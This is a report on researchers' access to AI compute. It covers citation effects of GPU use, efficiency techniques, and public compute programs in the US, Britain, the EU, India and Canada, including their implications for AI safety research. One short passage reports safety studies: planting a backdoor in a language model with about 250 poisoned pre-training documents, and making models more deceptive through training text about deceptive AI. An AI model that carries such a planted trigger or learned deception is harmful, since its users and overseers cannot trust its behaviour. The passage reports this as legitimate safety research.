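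Papers that used large machines are cited somewhat more than others, but less than we would expect if compute made research much better. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability received more than a fifth but less than a third of the citations, and won 20 to 33% of the awards.

The size of the difference depends on the measure. The table shows the estimated difference between papers with ten times the hardware and otherwise similar papers. The last column converts each estimate to half the hardware, using log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3.

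| Measure | Ten times the hardware | Half the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank within topic and year | +3.5 percentage points | −1.1 points |
| Citation rank within the wider field | +1.3 points (could be zero) | −0.4 points |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | −13% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited 10% | +3.8 points | −1.2 points |

A fall of one percentage point in rank looks trivial next to a 13% fall in citations. The two can differ because a few papers collect a very large number of citations, so they count heavily in the average but take up only a few places in a ranking. The first row is more useful to readers who care about the typical paper, and the third to those who think a field advances through a few outstanding papers.

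None of these figures shows what would happen to a researcher who lost half their chips, because well-known groups attract both GPUs and citations. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' and institutions' earlier record, in a slightly smaller sample, the first estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a group successful. In the basic model, a paper's hardware explained less than half a percent of the variation in citation rank.

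Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one with total computing speed. They also looked at 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. On average these used fewer GPUs than the accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar, which suggests that reviewers favor big experiments only slightly, if at all.

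### What the citation studies leave out

Citation studies miss papers that researchers never wrote. Suppose a group planned ten papers and dropped three for lack of GPUs. If the other seven are cited as often as the group's earlier papers, its average citations per paper stay the same, even though it has lost nearly a third of its research.

Figures drawn from published papers also miss much of the compute behind those papers. Only 39% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs. In a sample of 240 papers that reported GPUs, only 92 gave any information about how much the researchers had used them. Researchers who study a closed model through a lab's online service may report no hardware at all, although they are paying to use someone else's GPUs.

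The larger omission is in which projects academics take on, as they now build few of the models that use the most compute. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable AI models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs' share of these fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. Allen and Taufer note that by 2024, Epoch AI could not identify a single notable model from academia.

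Compute rents fell through most of 2023 and 2024, and academics did not return to building large models. The 2026 price rise therefore can't have caused the divide, and another fall in rents probably wouldn't close it. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the divide partly to causes other than money. Large clusters need specialized engineers, whom university groups rarely employ, and academics often prefer newer questions to small improvements in a field that companies have already explored thoroughly.

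Academics have moved toward subjects that need less compute. Across 25 branches of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% drop in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modeling, the drop was 2.8%. Many academics now study models that companies have trained and released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers about BERT and related models more than tripled at NeurIPS, a leading conference, between 2019 and 2021.

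Not training their own models is a smaller loss for interpretability researchers than it sounds, since they can study models that others have trained. But companies then decide which models academics can examine, and Besiroglu and colleagues expect the most influential systems to get less outside scrutiny as a result. A count of citations to BERT papers wouldn't show this, because it doesn't cover closed models that outsiders can't examine.

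A shortage may also change who does the research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence at major AI conferences. They attribute the growing distance between large companies and lower-ranked universities to access to compute. Gelles and colleagues found no gap in GPU-hours between academia and industry as a whole, but an average over all academics can hide a gap between rich and poor universities. The 2025 survey of department spending suggests that the gap between universities deserves more attention.

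### Can scarcity lead to better methods?

Researchers with few GPUs have a strong reason to use them efficiently. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much training time a university group can save without changing the training recipe. Pythia-1B would take 41 days to train on four A100s with ordinary settings, but takes 18 days with the best combination of known techniques. Across all the Pythia models they could compare, the techniques made training 4.3 times faster on average.

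Some of the techniques cost the user nothing, such as software that translates the model into instructions better suited to the chip. Others save memory and normally cost time:

- Activation checkpointing throws away some intermediate results and calculates them again when the training program needs them.
- Sharding splits the data that each GPU would otherwise hold in full, so that every GPU stores only a part.
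- Offloading moves some of that data from the GPU to the server's main memory.

Memory-saving techniques can speed up training even though each one adds work, because a GPU with more free memory can process more examples at once. They cut training time by up to 71% compared with using only techniques that add no work. On a single GPU, though, they only slowed the Pythia models down. With ordinary settings, 9 of 20 combinations of model and GPU type would not run, but with the right techniques, every combination that had at least two GPUs did.

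At Massed Compute's October price for an A100, the Pythia-1B run would cost about $5,300 with ordinary settings and $2,300 with the best ones. That saving is larger than the loss from the 2026 price rise, but a group can make it only once, and many had already done so before rents went up. Offloading has also become less attractive because it relies on server memory, the component whose price rose most.

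There are good scientific reasons for academics to do this kind of work. Khandelwal and colleagues mention CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Its early success seemed to come from a particular training objective, but about three years later, more careful experiments showed that researchers had given that objective too much credit. University groups might have found this out sooner if they had been able to afford the comparison. The shortage of compute didn't prompt a clever shortcut in this case.

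Finding ways to save compute also takes compute. The team tested nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours to learn which settings work best, more than it takes to train Pythia-1B once. It published the results so that other groups don't have to repeat the search. A group with barely enough compute for its main experiment is unlikely to run such a search, so these methods may come mostly from researchers with some GPUs to spare.

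## Who gets time on public research computers in the United States?

Researchers whose universities have too few GPUs can apply for free time on federally funded computers. ACCESS, an NSF program, takes requests from every field of science. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF runs with other federal agencies and private companies, takes projects that use or study AI. The two programs share some machines. Neither charges researchers, so higher compute rental prices can affect these researchers only by lengthening queues, shrinking awards or leading suppliers to withdraw.

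### How to apply

ACCESS decides who may use computers that universities and research centers run, typically with NSF money. NAIRR works in much the same way but also hands out cloud time, model access and software that companies donate. The table combines ACCESS's current rules with the NAIRR rules described in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of award | What to submit | Time to a decision | Size |
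|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | An abstract | About two weeks | Small, capped |
| ACCESS Discover | One page | About two weeks | Modest, capped |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Three to five pages | About two weeks | Larger, capped |
| ACCESS Maximize | A full proposal | Two rounds a year | No program-wide cap |
| NAIRR Start-Up | A form and an optional page | Two weeks | Capped; one machine for up to three months |
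| NAIRR research | Up to three pages | Up to three months, then one to three weeks to set up | No fixed cap; up to 12 months |

At the three smaller ACCESS levels, a project gets up to half of its credits at first and can request the other half after a progress report. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects with an adviser's guidance, which helps students who have a stipend but no money for compute.

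Maximize supplies most of the computing time. A panel judges each request on its merits without considering how busy the machines are. If approved requests far exceed the available time, ACCESS cuts them by formula, taking more from large awards than from small ones and giving priority to projects with NSF grants. A safety project funded by private donations would therefore have lower priority in a shortage, as would a group whose NSF grant had ended.

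Operators normally exchange credits for computer time at a fixed rate. But White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) note in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* that ACCESS also allows variable rates, so the operator of a crowded machine can charge more credits per hour. Like a market price, that rate would depend on demand, but on demand for one public machine rather than on what AI labs are paying.

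At NAIRR, at least two reviewers read each proposal and ask, among other things, whether the team is ready to start and needs these particular resources. A committee then matches the approved projects to machines and may give them less than they requested. Every supplier has a representative on that committee, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which offer access to their models. A lab's staff could therefore see a proposal to test that lab's own model. Applicants can ask to hide their proposals from the companies if they want only government-funded machines, but this option isn't available to an evaluator who wants free use of a closed model.

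An award covers compute but no salaries. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have funding for the research itself. They must also make their results public, which could be a problem for an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability.

Many AI researchers don't apply for time on public machines. Participants at an NSF workshop in May 2024 gave several reasons, summarized in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024). AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, and a public machine may have its longest queue just when they need it. They also find it hard to predict exploratory experiments well enough to justify them in a proposal. Moving code from a lab's own machine to a national one takes a lot of learning, and some researchers don't know that the national machines exist.

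NAIRR has since sped up small requests with its Start-Up award, which Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed as new in September 2025. Renting is still much faster for larger requests. In October 2026, a team that needed 500 H100-hours before a deadline in six weeks could have rented them for about $1,400, but it might not have heard back about a full NAIRR request until after the deadline.

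### Nonprofits qualify, but independent researchers don't

US nonprofits can apply to both programs, so a small safety organization is formally as eligible for computer time as a university. Companies can also apply to ACCESS if they publish the work.

Researchers without an institutional affiliation have less access. After an NSF notice in July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting new requests from anyone who is self-employed, retired or otherwise unaffiliated. It also refuses requests from projects that list an unaffiliated person as a user, and it no longer accepts personal email addresses. NAIRR requires every user to work through an eligible organization in the United States.

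Some AI safety researchers live on personal grants, so they would have to find a university or nonprofit willing to take them on before they could use public computers. This is a bigger problem in AI safety than in most sciences. Safety researchers abroad can join an ACCESS project if an American leads it and does a real share of the work, but NAIRR excludes them. Researchers who can't get public computing time often have to rent it at market prices.

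Eligibility also doesn't guarantee nonprofits much time. White and colleagues sorted use from 2014 to 2023 by type of institution and found that organizations outside the standard classification of US universities used about 8% of the computing time. That group includes government laboratories and companies as well as independent nonprofits, so the nonprofits' share must have been smaller.

### From AI safety to AI for science

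NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot asked for work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret, protecting them from attack and ensuring that they obey safety guarantees. It would consider health care, the environment and other subjects "secondarily".

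The NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects that May. A team at NYU Tandon planned to get image-and-text models to follow safety rules so they could be used in self-driving vehicles. Other teams worked on private synthetic data and on identifying farm pests.

By January 2026, NAIRR's priorities had widened. The first focus area that Dahan and colleagues list combines AI methods for scientific discovery with interpretability, security and trust. The others include automated laboratories, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and training students. One sample project is to benchmark existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust", so a safety evaluator still fits the program but now competes with many more kinds of applicant. Some donations are reserved for other subjects. Microsoft, for example, offers its A100s to selected NAIRR projects in AI for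 science.

It is unclear how many projects concern safety. In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects but did not break them down by topic. One rough test for safety research is whether a project's title mentions interpreting a model, testing its reliability or protecting it from attack. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) highlights four projects, two of which meet that test. One is about removing backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and one is about the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models. The other two are about farming and wildfires. AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists projects that IBM supports. Of the first five in alphabetical order, one meets the test, a project on interpreting models that handle several kinds of data.

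Three out of nine would imply about 270 of the 800. But the NSF chose its four as showpieces, and even if all nine had been picked at random, the true share could be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%. NAIRR publishes every project's title and abstract, so someone could replace this guess with a proper count in a few days.

The NSF also supports interpretability research outside NAIRR's grants of GPU time, by funding the National Deep Inference Fabric. This shared service lets researchers examine and change the internals of very large open-weight models without needing enough GPUs of their own to hold them.

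### How many chips are there?

CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines had as much computing capacity as about 5,000 H100s. The Summit supercomputer in Tennessee supplied 87.5% of that capacity, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024. The other machines together had the capacity of about 600 H100s.

NAIRR projects could also use only part of these machines' time, because most of the machines already served other sciences. CSET calculated that AI projects had received awards totaling 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations by mid-2024. That equals roughly 1.2 million H100-hours, or about ten days of the whole pool running at full speed.

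By January 2026, five federally funded machines offered 1,360 H100-class GPUs:

- Vista in Texas had 608.
- DeltaAI in Illinois had 456.
- Expanse AI in San Diego had 136.
- Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh and Anvil AI at Purdue had 80 each.

Other machines on the list had about 900 A100s and over 1,200 slower cards. If an A100 counts as a third of an H100 and the slower cards as a sixth or less, the whole list comes to roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents. This is far below the headline figure for 2024 but about three times what the pilot had without Summit. The total excludes donated cloud time, ordinary processors and a few specialized AI machines.

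The loss of Summit mattered less to safety researchers than its size suggests, because it accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, and almost none of the safety projects described earlier would have qualified. But 1,360 chips isn't many for a whole country, when Harvard's Kempner Institute alone has 808 H100s and H200s.

If the 1,360 chips ran all year, they would supply about 12 million GPU-hours. NAIRR shares that time with ACCESS and other users, and the split isn't public. If NAIRR got a quarter of it and divided it among 500 teams, each would have about 6,000 hours, enough for nearly any of the interpretability and fine-tuning studies described earlier, but not enough to pre-train a series of models for comparison.

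Researchers who need far more computing time can compete for the Department of Energy's newest supercomputers through a separate program, INCITE, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

### The $35 million award buys no chips

In September 2026 the NSF awarded up to $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, which is meant to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), the center will build a single national website for requests, coordinate the suppliers, and train and support users.

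NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), does not let the recipient spend the award on the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to choose and fund such computers, so the award will not add GPUs. The award is $7 million a year, which would have rented only about 290 H100s around the clock at October prices. Good support may well help more researchers than 290 chips would.

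Separate NSF grants pay for new chips. The largest is for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which has about $457 million in total funding. In April 2025, Antypas expected the facility to open in fiscal year 2027. Vista is its first phase, so this project already accounts for more than 40% of the H100-class GPUs on the January list.

States have also started to add machines. New York's Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutes, opened its first cluster in 2024 for researchers at its member institutions. California passed a law in 2025 that set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, which does not yet provide GPU time. The NSF has a program of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which the Operations Center will coordinate with NAIRR.

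### Who gets the time?

Most computing time goes to R1 universities, those with the highest level of research activity. White and colleagues found that from 2014 to 2023, these universities had 70.8% of the users of ACCESS and its predecessor, XSEDE, and used 77.3% of the computing time. There are about 146 R1 universities, while ACCESS now reports having served 2,082 institutions.

These figures imply that R1 users consumed about 40% more on average than users elsewhere. The concentration therefore comes mostly from the number of R1 users, and little of it comes from bigger awards. This doesn't prove unfairness, because R1 universities also employ many of the people who do this research. Counting users per active researcher would be a fairer comparison. The workshop participants thought that smaller institutions did face extra obstacles, since they rarely have anyone experienced with national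 machines who can coach applicants.

Time is far more concentrated among individuals. Between September 2022 and December 2023, about 10% of ACCESS users consumed about 90% of the computing time on its main systems, so an average award size would not represent most users. When users are grouped by project leader, the top 10% of leaders accounted for slightly under 80% of the time. Most users ran fewer than 50 jobs.

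The data end in 2023, so they cannot reflect the 2026 price rise, but they are useful as a baseline. If researchers at smaller institutions used to rent compute and can no longer afford to, their share of time on public machines should rise, provided they know how to apply and the machines have spare capacity.

### Is there enough for everyone who asks?

Demand exceeded supply from the beginning. In May 2024, NAIRR had resources for only 35 of the 50 projects that reviewers had approved, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the NSF's director, said that "we need more resources to be brought to the table". H100 rents were falling at the time, so the later rise in rents did not cause this shortage.

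By April 2025, Antypas had reported over 600 requests to NAIRR and 350 approved projects. Some of the remaining requests were probably still under review, and others may have been unsuitable for reasons unrelated to capacity.

The program reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, up to the middle of 2025, and about 900 a year later. Roughly 500 therefore joined in the same year that rents began to climb, nearly twice the earlier pace.

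This growth counts against the idea that public computing shrank as prices rose, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a team with a three-month Start-Up award counts as much as one with 50,000 GPU-hours. It also doesn't explain why the new teams came. Some may have stopped renting compute because of the price, but AI was spreading through every science anyway. The GPU share of computing on ACCESS's machines had already tripled in the three years to 2023, when H100 rental prices were still high, and ACCESS now reports a 900% increase in AI-related project activity.

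The GPU-hours that researchers requested and received in each round of 2026 would say more about a squeeze than the number of teams does.

### Which parts depend on market prices?

Government-owned machines depend least on compute prices. Once the NSF has paid for a GPU, higher rental prices can't take it away from researchers, and the operator can't sell the time to a frontier lab instead. Higher prices become a danger when a machine needs replacing. The January 2026 list still included over 470 V100s, which are two generations older than the H100. Allen and Taufer note that the current NSF award for running ACCESS also ends in 2027, but that is a budget decision rather than a result of compute prices.

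Company donations depend much more on prices. By the end of March 2025, NAIRR had made 266 awards of agency-supported resources and 172 of industry-supported ones, with some projects receiving both. Companies supplied about 39% of the awards, though these included software and model access as well as GPUs.

Three of the biggest donors, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, have since stopped accepting projects, at least temporarily. Dahan and colleagues' slides from January 2026 mark them as "On Pause". Amazon and Google are also two of the frontier labs' main suppliers, so the pauses are what one would expect if paying customers were pushing out researchers.

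The timing doesn't fit well, however, because H100 contract prices had hardly risen by January and increased sharply only afterward. The NSF had planned the pilot to last two years from January 2024, so the companies' original commitments may have run out. Dahan and colleagues give no reason for the pause. The pause alone is weak evidence for the donor route, but there would be good evidence if the three clouds stayed away for the rest of 2026 and said that they needed the capacity for customers.

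Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, a neocloud, were still offering cloud resources in January. Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is nearly as much as all the government computing time that CSET found AI projects had received by mid-2024, so a single mid-sized company can make a large difference to NAIRR by joining or leaving.

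Because Voltage Park's gift is a set number of hours, researchers don't lose anything when rental prices rise, but the company gives up more revenue. At one-year contract prices, a million H100-hours would have earned about $1.7 million in October 2025 and $2.4 million six months later. Voltage Park might keep its promise but be less willing to make another.

Cloud time that the government buys is the most exposed to rising prices. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a project at the University of Illinois that uses CloudBank, an NSF-funded service that gives researchers access to commercial clouds. If such a service has a fixed dollar budget and pays the going rate, its users lose hours when rents rise, just as they would if they rented the GPUs themselves. A long contract at a fixed price would delay the loss.

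## Who gets time on public research computers in Britain, the EU and elsewhere?

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives universities, companies and public bodies free computing time. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s. That is four times as many H100-class chips as the five American machines on NAIRR's January 2026 list, though Britain has a fifth of America's population. If the chips ran all year, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours.

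AIRR did not grow while rents were climbing. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a science minister said that Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch in July 2025. Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, had not grown either. Cambridge launched another machine, Zenith, in June. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reports that Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips and that the £36 million was meant to raise the Cambridge center's computing power sixfold.

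### How Britain awards time

The table lists the main ways to get time. Its sources are the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and the rules of individual calls.

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and trial runs | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
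| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger university or industry projects | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Research in the government's priority sciences | 200,000–1 million | Varies |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies, public bodies | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
| Turing AI Pioneer | Holders of this fellowship | About 500,000 | 3 years |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups the government backs | Up to 1 million | Varies |

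Gateway has no closing date, and almost all the interpretability and fine-tuning studies described earlier used less than its 10,000 hours. Renting an H100 for that long at Massed Compute's October price would cost about $27,000. A small safety project at a British university may therefore not need to rent. But Gateway is meant for newcomers and tests, so a group can't rely on it year after year.

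Academics have a harder time getting computer time for medium-sized projects. Five runs of the 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* would take about 31,500 hours, which is too much for Gateway and too little for the open access call. Rapid Access is only for companies, and wouldn't cover that many hours either.

The UK government's *AI open access call* offered 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Academic project leads had to be lecturers or the equivalent, so PhD students couldn't lead applications, although they can for small ACCESS awards. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals, and the organizers automatically rejected proposals from anyone who missed the review deadline. They then sorted the remaining proposals into three tiers. If proposals in the top tier requested more hours than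 were available, the organizers chose among them by lottery, and they could do the same in the middle tier until the hours ran out.

The call closed on July 17, and the first projects could start on August 24. That can be faster than a full NAIRR research award, but a researcher who had an idea in August had to wait for another call.

Companies also had to contribute money. For most kinds of work, the donated compute could make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs. If the government valued 50,000 hours at October's H100 price, about $136,500, a small company that tests AI systems would have had to spend at least $58,500 of its own. At twice the price, the same hours would have required $117,000. Academic organizations were exempt.

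### Safety research has its own track, but of unknown size

AI safety was not among the open access call's six priorities, which were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. AI for scientific discovery includes new algorithms and software tools, so an interpretability group could probably argue that its work fits there. It would still be at a disadvantage, because fit with the priorities was one of the four scoring criteria.

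Britain also reserves time for safety research through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the science department (DSIT), guarantees AISI dedicated access to public research computers, and AISI decides how to use its hours. None of the American programs described earlier reserves computing time for safety in this way.

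The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute, but that is the value of the whole program, not of the institute's share. The number of hours it receives does not seem to be public. For comparison, its annual funding is £66 million.

One safety team described in the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) used public computing time to test how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model during pre-training. About 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The test required pre-training models of many sizes, which few university groups can afford to do on rented chips.

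The other team, from Geodesic Research, added invented news, research articles and fiction about AI to the pre-training data. Training on text about deceptive AI made models more deceptive, while text about well-behaved AI made them less so, even when it was only 0.1% of the data. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments.

AISI took part in both projects, so neither is evidence that a safety group without government partners can get comparable amounts of time. The university chose which ten projects to present, so the two on safety are weak evidence of how much of the machine's time goes to safety research. The university gives GPU-hours for several of the other projects, including 50,000 for financial forecasting and over half a million for British language models, but not for these two.

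### Start-ups asked for more than the machine could supply

In July 2026, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the center that runs Isambard-AI, said on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node* podcast that the machine was "full all the time now". A government official said on the same episode that it had not been completely full a few months earlier. Isambard-AI therefore filled up at about the same time as private clouds sold out.

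That timing suggests but doesn't prove that high rents drove researchers to Isambard-AI. The machine was new, and supercomputers take time to attract users whatever GPUs cost to rent. It had about 4,000 users after a year, more than its operators expected. DSIT had also called Britain's older public systems "routinely oversubscribed" in July 2025, when H100 rents were still falling.

The best figures on demand come from start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (June 2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, asking for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much, even with no other users. At the March contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $157 million. Some start-ups may have applied because they couldn't rent GPUs that spring, but many companies would ask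 for free compute in any year.

Sovereign AI, the government's program for backing British AI companies, responded by doubling the compute available to those companies. On a machine that is always full, extra hours for start-ups must come out of other users' time, unless Zenith or an unused reserve supplied them. Academics could therefore lose time even though AIRR charges them nothing and no frontier lab can outbid them.

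The government may also get something back from a start-up that it wouldn't get from a university. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that when the government gave the coding company Cosine 500,000 GPU-hours, its venture arm secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round. Allocating public chips to a university may therefore mean giving up a chance to invest in a company, as well as another experiment. If AI companies become more valuable, governments will have more reason to favor them.

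Universities still get large amounts of time. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside 6 million hours over three years for one group of fellows. The open access call and the 2-million-hour Innovator route bring the total to roughly 12 million hours in a year, about a quarter of what Isambard-AI can supply. The government does not seem to publish how the rest is divided among AISI, start-ups, AI for Science and smaller awards.

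Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, but that could mean applicants asked for 1% more time than was available or ten times as much. The share of requested time that was awarded, which was 90% for ACCESS in 2024, is much more useful. The same figure for each British call would show whether academics' chances fell in 2026.

### When Britain buys more chips

McIntosh-Smith describes Isambard-AI's first term as five years, so it should run until about 2030. But DSIT warned in July 2025 that most other public systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, so Britain has had to plan replacements just as server prices were rising.

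DSIT intends to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 exaflops, a measure of peak speed. The largest planned addition is a £750 million machine. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) gives expected opening dates of early 2028 for the first phase and the financial year 2029/30 for the full service, so the machine won't help anyone short of compute now. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for new kinds of chips specialized for inference. These could suit evaluators who run open-weight models many times, but they would suit interpretability research only if users can read and alter a model's activations on them.

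The remaining £350 million has to pay for established hardware and the data center. Isambard-AI cost £225 million in total, or about £41,000 per chip. At that rate, £350 million would buy about 8,500 chips, or about 6,100 if costs were 40% higher. The new chips will be faster than GH200s, but higher costs would still mean researchers get fewer of them.

Britain has also begun to give out rented compute. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. Universities couldn't apply, and companies had only a week to do so. A 25% price increase like CoreWeave's in July 2026 would reduce the hours these credits could buy by 20%.

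### The EU is fastest for start-ups

The EU and other participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. By February 2026, it had procured 12 of them and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, which combine AI supercomputers with data, training and technical support (EuroHPC JU, 2026). According to EU Space (2026), total investment from 2021 to 2027 is about €10 billion, and the largest AI Factories are expected to have about 25,000 advanced processors each, over four times as many as Isambard-AI.

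Small companies and start-ups get free time with little delay. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, describes three options:

- Playground gives beginners a small amount of time within two working days.
- Fast Lane gives experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days.
- Large Scale is for projects that need more than 50,000 hours, and has several application deadlines.

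Fast Lane awards last up to three months and Large Scale awards up to a year, according to Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency. Larger companies can pay for what they use.

These three options are part of the industrial call, which accepts applicants only from industry. An interpretability start-up could have 50,000 hours by the following week, but a university group with the same idea would have to apply through EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, which is open to scientists with or without a European grant. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center, also lists Benchmark and Development access for tests and smaller jobs, and Regular and Extreme Scale access for bigger ones.

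The science call seems somewhat more favorable to safety research than Britain's open access call. According to LUMI, the call emphasizes ethical AI and advanced foundation models (large, general-purpose models). But this emphasis doesn't reserve a share of computing time for those topics, and a project on ethical AI may not involve testing or interpreting dangerous models. British researchers can also apply because the UK takes part in EuroHPC.

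EuroHPC warns science applicants that high demand may limit access to some parts of its machines. It measures their awards in node-hours, where a node is one server. A node-hour on an older machine provides much less computation than one on a newer machine, so the total node-hours awarded across Europe would be a poor measure of how much compute scientists received. Sorting the awards by topic would require reading each project's description.

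The EU also plans AI gigafactories. The European Commission proposed in 2025 that each have about 100,000 chips, four times as many as the largest AI Factories. EuroHPC JU (2026) opened the call for proposals on July 30, 2026. The gigafactories are meant to serve researchers, public bodies and businesses, particularly start-ups and smaller companies. Since the winning bidders still have to build sites and buy chips, gigafactories are more exposed to hardware prices than the systems EuroHPC already runs.

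### India subsidizes rent, and Canada does some of both

India relies mostly on chips that private companies own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, cloud companies bid to supply GPU time, and the government pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. By late 2025 companies had offered to supply more than 38,000 GPUs through the scheme, at an average of about ₹65, or $0.75, an hour. That total doesn't measure how many GPUs researchers were using.

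A percentage subsidy makes compute cheaper but does not protect users from a price rise. If the full price rises by 41%, the 60% that the researcher pays rises by 41% too, and so does the government's share. India sets rates through tenders, so users may not pay more until the next tender.

The best-known awards have gone to companies building Indian language models. One of them, Sarvam AI, was allotted 4,096 H100s for six months. At full use that is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Britain's whole open access call offered. A national total of allocated compute that includes such an award could rise sharply even if academics got nothing.

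In December 2024, Canada announced a C$2 billion plan with up to C$1 billion for public computing infrastructure, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centers and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy compute. Compute rental prices directly affect only the money for companies' purchases. A national plan's budget is a poor guide to how much compute researchers get, since half of Canada's is for private data centers and companies' purchases.

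### What governments publish

| | Hours awarded to researchers | Share for safety research | Exposure to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Budgets for some calls, about 12 million a year | A dedicated track for AISI, size unclear | Low until machines need replacing; high for cloud credits |
| EU | Measured in node-hours on different machines | No reserved share apparent | Low for existing machines; high for gigafactories |
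| India | Mixed with large awards to companies | No reserved share apparent | High, though tenders delay it |
| Canada | Plan gives budgets in dollars, not hours | No reserved share apparent | Low for existing machines; high for purchases |

Britain has the clearest information on who gets time, because several of its calls state a budget in GPU-hours, but those budgets don't show how much time was used. The University of Bristol says that research teams have "logged millions of GPU hours" in a year when the machine could have supplied nearly 50 million. Monthly totals of the hours used by universities, companies and AISI would show whether start-ups had displaced researchers after June 2026.

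None of the four publishes enough data to calculate what share of computing time goes to safety research. Counting projects would not give that share, because one pre-training study can use as much time as a hundred studies of steering or probing, and a medical AI project might include serious interpretability work without mentioning safety in its title.

### Can public machines catch up with the companies?

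The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, judged that public efforts of this kind were unlikely to close the gap with AI companies. Later figures support that. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, over 300 times as many.

Britain's planned expansion will do little to change this. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic probably had in 2025. To grow twentyfold in five years, AIRR has to grow by about 82% a year. A company that doubled its compute every year would have 32 times as much in that time, and the leading labs have recently been increasing theirs three- or fourfold a year.

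The EU's public computing programme is larger than Britain's, but its budget is also small compared with what AI labs spend. Its 19 AI Factories would have 475,000 processors in total if each had 25,000, the number expected only for the largest. One gigafactory of the size first proposed would match Britain's target for 2030. The EU's €10 billion for 2021 to 2027 is less than Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX in rent for one year.

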